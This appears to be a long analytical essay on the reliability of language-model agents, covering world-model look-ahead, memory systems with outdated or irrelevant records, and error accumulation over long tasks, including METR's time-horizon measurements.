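Q is the average outcome of the simulations that took action a in state s. N(s) is the number of simulations that passed through the state, and N(s, a) is the number that took the action there. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so the search doesn't rule out an action just because its early results were poor. The constant c sets the weight of this term.

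Accuracy on the question set with the lowest scores averaged 59.8% with greedy choice, 63.3% with beam search, 66.5% with simple look-ahead and 71.8% with FLARE. To save computation, FLARE simulates only a few promising actions in each state. Without this restriction, it needed 61,000 tokens instead of 21,000 to reach about the same accuracy.

The argument assumes that the scores ignore the future. If the agent scored the trial of 100 records by its expected total, it would give the trial 13 points and choose it without any search. Reinforcement learning is meant to produce this kind of score. A model that reasons before it acts can also consider consequences, so its choices aren't necessarily greedy.

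One of the paper's own results supports this objection. On simulated household tasks, an untrained agent that decided step by step succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent that reasoned before acting and was trained with reinforcement learning did nearly as well without search, succeeding 77.4% of the time.

A search that looks three commands ahead on Friday won't reach Sunday's invoices. Unless the agent also plans in larger stages, it has to estimate how promising the situation is at the end of each simulated sequence. It has to learn to make such estimates, so search depends on training too.

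### Agents with a perfect simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make better decisions when given a perfect simulator, as they should if look-ahead is useful. The study used nine models that accept images and compared three modes. In one, the agent didn't know about the simulator. In the normal mode, it could choose at each turn whether to simulate an action or carry it out. In the forced mode, it had to simulate every action first.

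The four interactive tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location in a 3D scene, handling objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. For these, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment in its current state, so its predictions were always right. Poor prediction therefore can't explain the failures.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Attempts in which it simulated |
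|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average when they could simulate. Qian and colleagues report a fall of up to 5%, but the average for Llama-4-Maverick, which simulated in almost every attempt, fell by 8 points. The two GPT-5 models gained slightly. The published usage rates imply that each average covers 684 attempts, so a change of one or two points could easily be chance, but a change of 8 points is hard to explain by chance. Some changes on individual tasks were larger than the changes in the averages. On the frozen lake, GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89%, while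 Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 61% to 45%.

The other half of the study used four sets of questions about images, mostly about where things are in space. The simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator, which produced an image of whatever the model asked it to imagine. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. Average accuracy changed by at most one point. Unlike the exact copies, Wan2.1 sometimes produced flawed images, so the visual results are weaker evidence of how well the agents used good predictions.

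The agents misused about 15% of the rollouts. In the interactive tasks, they often looped or kept replanning without making progress. In the image tasks, they tended to settle on an answer and use the simulator to confirm it. A vague request could produce a picture that fitted the wrong answer and made the model more confident in it. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several rival hypotheses and choosing the one that best fits what the agent can see.

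Forcing the agents to simulate made their results even worse. Agents that simulated more often also failed more often, though this may be because they simulated more on hard tasks. The rules of the test may also explain part of the decline. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, each simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates every move can make only half as many real ones.

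These results show that a good world model isn't enough to make an agent look ahead well. LeCun's design partly avoids the problem because a fixed search procedure uses the world model to choose the action, so the design doesn't rely on a language model to decide when to simulate or to interpret the result. FLARE works similarly. The failures are mainly evidence against giving a simulator to an agent that hasn't been trained to use one.

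### Learning when to look ahead

An agent can learn to use its own predictions. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on three puzzle games without telling it the rules. After a game, the model wrote down the rules it had inferred and some advice on strategy. In the next games, it used those rules to predict the result of each possible move, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for winning. It eventually won 97% of games in Frozen Lake, 84% in Sokoban and 54% in Minesweeper, where an untrained version that knew the true rules won 26%.

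In Minesweeper, an agent that didn't write down rules during training hardly improved, so the explicit rules seem to have mattered. But the same network predicted the results, evaluated them and chose the moves, so this is as much an example of a well-trained model as of a separate world model.

A harness can also show the agent predictions only when they are likely to be useful. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*. Whenever the agent proposed an action, a separate 27-billion-parameter model predicted what would follow, and the agent could revise the action after seeing the prediction. The researchers varied how far ahead the model predicted.

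| Forecast | Success on science tasks | Success on web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Entire remaining run | 65.6% | 71.1% |

Forecasts of the next observation often contained too little information to be useful. Forecasts of the rest of the run worked well on the science tasks but slightly lowered success on the web tasks, perhaps because more of their details were wrong.

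Most forecasts didn't change the agent's action. In a sample of 400 that did, 76.8% predicted a failure or a lack of progress, compared with 29.0% of those that didn't. The team therefore trained a model called PAWM to issue a warning only when it predicts a problem. They trained it first on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, then on whether its warnings helped Claude succeed. With PAWM, the success rate rose to 78.9% on the science tasks and 80.4% on the web tasks.

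This is the best evidence here that a separate model can help an already capable agent. But PAWM had been trained in the same environments, while Claude's weights stayed fixed. PAWM may have helped mainly by supplying information about those environments, and a Claude model with the same training might not have needed it. *Seer* (2026) describes a similar approach for small research agents. The system trains a simulator and an evaluator on records of real runs, and uses them to compare possible actions before an unmodified agent calls a tool.

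### Errors along a rollout

Outside such experiments, simulators make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate. After the first imagined step, a world model predicts from its own last prediction instead of a real observation. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a rollout of 10 steps is entirely right 90% of the time, and one of 100 steps only 37% of the time. A single error can also make later ones more likely. If the model wrongly predicts that the order table has finished copying, everything it predicts about the billing tests will be based on that error.

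Search tends to favour plans that the model overrates, because it picks the plan with the best predicted result. Suppose 20 plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 19 points. This bias grows as the agent compares more plans.

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026), Ni, Liu and colleagues tested models including GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol and found both problems. Errors accumulated along rollouts, and the models overestimated how often plans would succeed. One of the two test environments was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. GPT-6-Sol predicted the entire next board correctly 40.5% of the time when given every player's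 orders, but only 7.5% of the time when given one player's orders, which is all a real player would have. The accuracy of a small Qwen model trained on records of the game fell from 65.1% to 20.8%.

Larger models and longer histories helped little. In the phases with the most interaction, no model did better than the simple rule that the player's own orders succeed and everyone else does nothing. Most tests of language world models don't have this difficulty, because nothing in them changes unless the agent acts. A world model for the migration would have to predict the actions of others too, since customers change their addresses and a second sub-agent writes to the same tables. Ni and colleagues still found that imagined games could help to train a policy, so a simulator that isn't good enough for planning may still be useful for training.

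Chen and colleagues describe one remedy, a system called WALL-E that learns explicit rules from the real environment to keep its rollouts accurate. WorldEvolver, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, corrects its predictions while the agent works, without retraining any model. It combines three methods:

- It stores every real transition and looks up the five whose actions most resemble the one under consideration.
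- When a prediction turns out wrong, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake. The rule gains or loses weight as later observations support or contradict it.
- It shows the agent a prediction only if the model was confident enough in it.

WorldEvolver measures confidence as

q = exp( (1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ) ), with the sum running over the n tokens of the prediction.

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The system also limits drift by predicting only one step ahead, but its predictions then cover only immediate consequences.

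With Gemma-4-26B as the world model, the share of predictions that exactly matched the real observation rose from 3.6% to 52.9% on household tasks and from 0.4% to 51.6% on science tasks. Task success improved much less, by about 2 percentage points on household tasks and 8 on science tasks for the two Gemma agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. With GPT-5.4-mini, success rose in two comparisons and fell in two, by between 1.5 and 3.3 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four.

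An agent that already predicts well has less to gain from another source's predictions, and a wrong prediction does no harm unless it changes an action and the agent can't correct the result. When Zhang and colleagues kept erasing WorldEvolver's memory, exact predictions on the science tasks fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, but task success fell by only about one point. The agents had five attempts at each task, which gave them several chances to recover. The migration agent gets only one chance to delete the old records, so a wrong prediction could do far more harm there.

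Discarding low-confidence predictions is also risky, because a correct prediction of a rare failure may get a low probability, while a routine success message is easy to predict with confidence. WorldEvolver's filter could therefore remove the most important warning. PAWM's filter passes on only warnings, so it seems the safer choice before a deletion.

A world model may be more useful for estimating the current situation than for simulating the future. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a driver about to change lanes. A simulator may generate a future in which the blind spot is empty, but the driver needs to know whether a car is there now. Most world models for language agents predict the results of actions and leave the agent to work out the current situation.

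### An experiment to settle the question

Most of these comparisons used older agents. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and later models may handle simulations better. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, wrote its own simulation of the patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 maze, though this doesn't show how much the simulation contributed to its score.

A better test would train two copies of one strong late-2026 model with the same amount of computation. One copy would learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other could also consult a simulator during training. Researchers would then test both copies without a simulator, with a learned world model, and with an exact replica of the environment. Agents without a simulator would get extra reasoning time to offset the computation used for simulation, and simulated actions wouldn't count against the turn limit. The tasks would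 have to include irreversible actions whose harm appears many steps later, in forms the agents hadn't encountered in training.

If an exact copy of the environment gave no advantage even to the agent that had practised with one, a separate world model would be unnecessary for such tasks. If the exact copy helped and the learned model didn't, the problem would be the learned model's poor predictions. If simulators helped only the agent that had practised with them, the failures that Qian and colleagues found would seem to come from a lack of training. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70% would take about 350 attempts per condition, which is practical for simulated household tasks but hardly so for runs that last several days.

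## Does keeping more memory make an agent more reliable?

Even a perfect simulator won't protect the archived accounts if the orchestrator no longer considers the rule about them. People who credit the harness expect better memory to prevent such lapses. In experiments, however, agents often fail to ignore records they don't need and overlook records they do need, so keeping more records isn't necessarily the safer choice.

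### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Most memory benchmarks have a model read a long history and then answer questions about it. The model can tell from the question which fact matters and when. If someone asks the orchestrator on Sunday which accounts it must leave alone, it may answer correctly but an hour later write a command that deletes the whole table. Nobody asks about archived accounts when it writes that command, so the agent has to notice by itself that the rule applies.

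*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on what they remember. For example, a simulated user agrees on a refund with the agent in one session but tells it not to pay yet. In a later session, the agent has to pay the refund, and only its memory contains the amount. A program then checks what the agent did. GPT-4.1-mini never succeeded without memory, but with memory it succeeded on 55% to 100% of the simplest tasks, depending on the memory system and the type of work.

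In a harder version, the user changed the amount between the two sessions. A memory system that searched by meaning found the latest amount in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A recall test that checked only the retrieved text would have counted all 55 as successes. The old amount was often in the prompt too, but that can't fully explain the agent's failures to use the new one. On tasks that combined several facts, agents with a complete transcript of the earlier sessions still left facts unused in up to half the cases.

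An agent may also have a good reason not to act. Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the revised refund correctly and then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the user's statement was the only evidence for the new amount. The benchmark counted this as a failure.

*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios, also reports that models which recognise a memory as outdated don't necessarily apply the new information. Scores on one recall test may not even indicate how well a system will do on another. Rankings on existing memory benchmarks did not predict results on *MemDerive* (2026), which uses questions whose answers depend on several changing records.

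### A second agent that gives reminders

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, uses the term "behavioral state decay" for when information loses its influence on what an agent does during a long task, even though the information may still be in the context window. For example, an agent might note a requirement early on and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or see a command fail and soon try almost the same one again.

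Their remedy is a second agent that watches the first and keeps notes. At every step in the main experiments, this memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and its notes. It updates the notes, which cover stable facts, past attempts with their results, and a private assessment of progress. Then it decides whether to add a short reminder to the acting agent's next prompt or stay silent. In the migration, the memory agent could stay silent while the first sub-agent copies tables, then mention the archived accounts when the orchestrator prepares the deletion.

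The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* describes a case from a simulated airline. A customer claimed Gold status, although the records listed him as an ordinary member. An agent working without reminders paid him compensation. Another agent had the help of a memory agent, which reminded it to rely on the records.

Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tested it with two acting models.

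| Benchmark | Acting model | Success alone | Success with memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 command-line tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 customer-service conversations) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The memory agent did better in all four comparisons, but the differences are small. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet's gain is seven tasks and Opus's is two. If the runs were independent and memory made no difference, a gap as large as Sonnet's would occur about 28% of the time on Terminal-Bench and 10% of the time on τ²-Bench.

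It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from memory. Wu and colleagues compared several variants on τ²-Bench with Sonnet as the acting model. The full system scored 61.2%, and a version that had to give a reminder at every step scored 61.5%. A version with no stored notes, in which Opus only read the recent steps and gave advice, scored 60.8%, so much of the benefit may come from having a stronger model check Sonnet's work. The full system did beat the version that always gave reminders, by 64.3% to 63.5%, when the three types of customer service were weighted equally, and the case for letting the system stay silent rests on that average. Putting all the notes in every prompt did worse, at 58.6%, which at least suggests that selecting them helps.

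Giving useful reminders is a skill. An untrained Qwen3.5-27B used as the memory agent lowered the acting agent's average reward on one set of tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, it raised the reward to 0.734.

### When the facts change

An outdated reminder can do harm. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks. For a stretch of 40 tasks, the right tool changed without warning. During that stretch, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every record in use, succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory and 95.0% for one that retired contradicted records. A simple program made the choices, so these figures show how outdated records affect an agent that follows them, not how often a language model would follow them.

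When an agent searches its memory by meaning, old records can keep newer ones from being retrieved. Suppose it has twelve notes from Friday and Saturday that the billing program uses the old database, and one from Sunday that the program has switched. If the harness retrieves the five closest matches, all five may be old. The old wording may also fit the question better. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who states a personal best of 27:12 over five kilometres and later mentions in passing that they beat a time of 25:50. A search for the personal best typically returns the older, plainly stated time.

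In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, a single old record was enough to make the agent keep using a tool that had worked before but was now the wrong one. An agent without memory didn't favour that tool. Even a memory that replaced each record with the latest success scored only 21.0%, because the old record stayed until the agent happened to succeed with a different tool.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which append-only memory is worse than none:

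ξη > b.

Here ξ is the probability that an outdated record reaches the prompt, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit of the records that are still correct. If an outdated record appears in 60% of prompts and the agent follows it half the time, it spoils 30% of decisions. Memory then helps only if the other records raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

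TEPA, their remedy, gives each record a key for its subject, such as the date format of the payment table, and a value. It estimates how reliable a record is from its number of confirmations s and contradictions f:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

A record leaves active use if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since a record with ten confirmations would stay active through 24 contradictions. A second rule therefore retires a record when its recent success rate drops below 34%, once it has at least three outcomes. Retired records go into an archive, where people can inspect them and the system can restore them. TEPA failed on about two of the 40 tasks after the change, mostly at the start. With retirement switched off, its success rate fell to 21.1%.

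Retiring memories slightly worsens results when nothing has changed. TEPA led append-only memory by 74.0 percentage points during the reversal but by only 16.7 over all 160 tasks, which implies that it trailed by an average of about 2 points on the other tasks.

Outdated memory can also mislead language models. *When Memory Lies* (2026) describes agents navigating a simulated space with deadly holes. GPT-4o reached its goal 28.8% of the time without memory, but only 14.4% of the time when it relied on an outdated memory of the layout. Its death rate rose from 28.0% to 74.4%. Removing the outdated entries raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points, but having no memory remained competitive or safer for the Claude and Qwen models in the study.

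### When irrelevant records pile up

More memory can also make an agent less reliable when every record is true. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence for each question fixed and added up to 400 unrelated conversations, which increased the average history from about 4,200 tokens to a million. They counted an answer only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory at most twice.

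| Memory system | Model | No added conversations | 400 added conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 58.2% |
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-32B | 82.6% | 63.5% |
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 68.8% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-32B | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 80.1% |

HippoRAG searched once and increasingly led to wrong answers. LiCoMemory can follow several links. With it, the smallest model often exceeded the limit of two searches, while the larger ones usually stayed within it. Reliability did fall, but the right combination of model and memory system can prevent this, at least up to a million tokens.

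*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that as the history grew, GPT-4o-mini seldom answered that it couldn't find a fact and increasingly gave a similar but wrong one, although none of the facts had changed. A migration agent could similarly look for one table's date format and apply another's.

### Correcting and discarding records

Research has concentrated on accumulating and retrieving information, which is easier than governing, repairing or discarding it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found this imbalance after classifying 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. It calls rollback, which undoes a bad record and its consequences, the rarest capability. The paper covers a selection of the research, so it shows the direction of the imbalance better than its size.

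Products can have the same imbalance. *StaleBench* (2026) examined two versions of Mem0, a widely used memory system. The older version could update or delete records as new information came in. On the test data, it made 269 additions, 149 updates and 31 deletions, and ended with 238 records. The newer version only adds records when new information comes in, and it ended with 857. It still has a function for updating a record, but an agent's developers have to call it separately.

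### Is the problem memory or its management?

Defenders of the third view reply that these are failures of memory management. Du's definition of memory includes resolving contradictions and deleting entries, so a system that only adds records is incomplete. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) distinguishes what an agent stores from what it uses for a particular answer. For example, an old address may be useless for sending a new invoice but essential for finding out where last year's went.

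Several of the experiments support this reply. TEPA and append-only memory received the same tasks, and retiring records accounted for nearly all of the difference in their results. In Mishra and Mishra's tests of changed facts, three models succeeded 30% to 95% of the time with search by meaning, depending on the type of work. They succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with a summary that a language model rewrote after each session, and always with the full transcript, so the old values did no harm when the order of events was clear. But the transcript cost 2.7 times as much per session as no memory, and it can't grow indefinitely.

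Other results show that managing memory well is hard. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that an agent that kept rewriting its lessons could get worse even at the problems it had learned them from. In one experiment, its score rose from 43.2 to 50.0 when it could only add lessons, and to 70.0 when it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing new ones. In *AMBER* (2026), web agents that overwrote their notes soon lost the error messages. They repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added notes.

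Deciding which memories to retire is also difficult. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) gives the example of a user who says she drives a blue sedan and later mentions a silver hatchback. She may have replaced the car or may own both, so the system should ask before it discards anything. Expiry dates avoid such judgments, but they assume that facts change at a known rate. In *ERRAND* (2026), an expiry policy fell from 68.3% to 46.7% as facts changed up to ten times faster, while a system that adapted its checks to the rate of change stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

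Managing memory also discards information that turns out to matter. On *MemDerive*'s questions, four memory systems scored between 30% and 48%, while a plain keyword search of the original records scored 58%. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a managed record of current facts that scored 90.9% on questions about a coding project, while a model given the full history scored 82.1%. However, the record's developers had used the same data to design its rules. The record scored only 41.0% on another benchmark, where most questions were about single details buried in unrelated conversations. TEPA has a similar weakness on very long histories, where it scored 0% and append-only memory scored 35%.

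The defenders are right that storing a record does no harm by itself, since a record can mislead an agent only after it reaches the prompt. But that is nearly true by definition, and it would let them blame any failure on poor selection of records. Their claim is substantive only if some practical method can keep an agent reliable as its history grows. The most promising design, used by TEPA and *MoM*, keeps the original records in an archive and gives the agent a short view of what is currently true. This lets the system reverse a mistaken update, which is impossible once the old value is gone, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will act on the view.

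### Tests that would separate the two readings

In one useful test, researchers give the agent exactly the current facts that a decision requires. Any remaining failures come from how the agent uses information, and better storage or search can't fix them. On *MemDerive*'s most complex questions, a model given the right evidence scored 86.8%, while the memory systems scored 15% to 25%, so most of those failures came from how the systems managed memory. But agents failed some of Mishra and Mishra's tasks that combined several facts even with everything in the prompt, which suggests that those failures came from how the agents used the information.

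Researchers also need to vary the number of records separately from the conflicts between them, as *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) does. Otherwise, a larger memory will usually contain more outdated records, and researchers can't tell whether its size or the outdated records caused a failure. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) adds checks at each stage: whether the agent can find the original record, whether a verified correction replaces it, whether the old value keeps coming back later, and which value the final answer uses.

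These tests mostly score answers, whereas a version for long-running agents would score what the agent does when nobody mentions the relevant fact. In the migration, researchers could stop many copies of the run just before the deletion and give each orchestrator the full log, a managed memory, a hand-picked list of current facts, or the same list with a reminder about the archived accounts. They would then repeat the test with a log ten times as long. If orchestrators with the hand-picked list spared the archived accounts and those with the managed memory didn't, the memory system would be at fault. If orchestrators with the list deleted the accounts and those with the reminder spared them, the ones with the list would have had the right information and not used it, which is the failure that Wu and colleagues describe. If even those with the reminder deleted the accounts, no improvement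 to memory could help, and the remedy would have to be better training or a block on the deletion.

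## Do errors build up as tasks get longer?

By the time the orchestrator considers deleting the old records, it and its sub-agents have taken hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them may still be in the data. The arithmetic for a world model's rollouts applies here too. If a single mistake ruins the task, a task of n steps, each right with probability p whatever happened before, succeeds with probability

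P(success) = pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success is 50% | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

LeCun used this arithmetic in 2023 to argue that models that generate text one token at a time are "doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. The task length at which an agent succeeds with probability s is

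H = ln s / ln p,

so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% looks like slowing progress on a test of single steps, yet each improvement doubles the number of steps the agent can complete.

Both conclusions assume that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent errs at one step in a hundred but catches nine errors in ten before they do damage, only one step in a thousand has an uncaught error, so the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of 693 steps instead of 69. The voting in the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment had to cut the error rate to about one in 1.5 million moves just to give an even chance of finishing. Converting a trial batch of a hundred records can also catch errors before they do damage, but a check made after an irreversible action can't repair it.

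### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so one mistake didn't make later turns count as wrong.

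Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with constant accuracy would have to get about one turn in 22 wrong to do that badly. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though their additional knowledge was of no use in the task.

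Accuracy fell as the run went on, possibly because the growing context confused the models or because their own earlier mistakes did. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When the history had more errors, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

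When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier errors no longer lowered their accuracy. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their work solved only part of the problem.

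This complicates the advice on memory, since the web agents that lost their error messages repeated rejected actions more often. A harness should probably keep a note that an action failed, but replace the faulty output with the correct one. In the migration, the first sub-agent needs a note in its context that it once misread the dates, rather than a thousand misread dates.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps. These models are old now, and adding numbers is much simpler than administering a database. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in simulated household tasks, online shopping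 and web research, but their results suggest it is a smaller problem for models that reason.

### Runs that suddenly collapse

Some agents fail by never recovering from a single mistake, rather than by slowly losing accuracy. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. No single decision was hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and didn't recover. In these runs, an agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then spend the rest of the run on increasingly irrelevant actions. These failures were not clearly related to when the context window filled up.

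The same model could therefore run the business well in one attempt and ruin it in another, so average accuracy per step is a poor guide to how a particular run will go. In the later Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 on average. That average would be hard to reach if most runs collapsed early, but it doesn't show how many still did.

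### How METR fits a time horizon

Most of the data on how success changes with length come from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it introduced the time horizon with 170 software and research tasks of very different lengths. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

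P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β = 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

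Because the horizon is measured in human working time, Claude's 11-day Fermat run doesn't mean it has an 11-day horizon. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. In its long tasks, each repair to a complex system may reveal a new problem, and someone has to remember what they have already tried. These tasks may therefore be harder at each step as well as longer, so they are an imperfect test of whether errors build up.

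From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's success might follow a simpler curve than METR's. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Success then halves each time the task grows by h:

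P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the multiplication formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

METR's first estimates of the horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit the prediction well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the estimates for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5.

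| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, but their reliability also fell less with each additional hour of task length. The 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, more than doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

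A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if Ord were right about each kind. Suppose the agent's success rate halves with every 16 hours of task length on the easy half of the tasks, and with every hour on the hard half. The 50% horizon for the whole mixture is then about 3 hours and the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, which is closer to a fifth of the 50% horizon than a third. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

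METR has direct evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third of the tasks and failed in all six at another third. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, all six would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Most of these failures therefore came from something in the task that stopped GPT-5 every time, rather than from random slips. A longer task has more places for such an obstacle, so success can still fall with length, but trying again or taking a vote among attempts won't get the agent past it.

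### The results of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The horizon is still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

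The models did worse when the work required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models did actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

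Accumulated errors don't easily explain these weaknesses, since scoring an argument takes few steps. Training is a likelier cause, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, and no program can check whether a research direction was worth choosing. This limits what a firm can learn about its own work from a time horizon measured on programming tasks. A program can mostly check a table conversion, but deciding whether the billing tests cover enough cases before the deletion takes judgment.

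### Criticisms of the measurements

METR's January 2026 set contained 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the measured time horizon. When METR changed its set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%.

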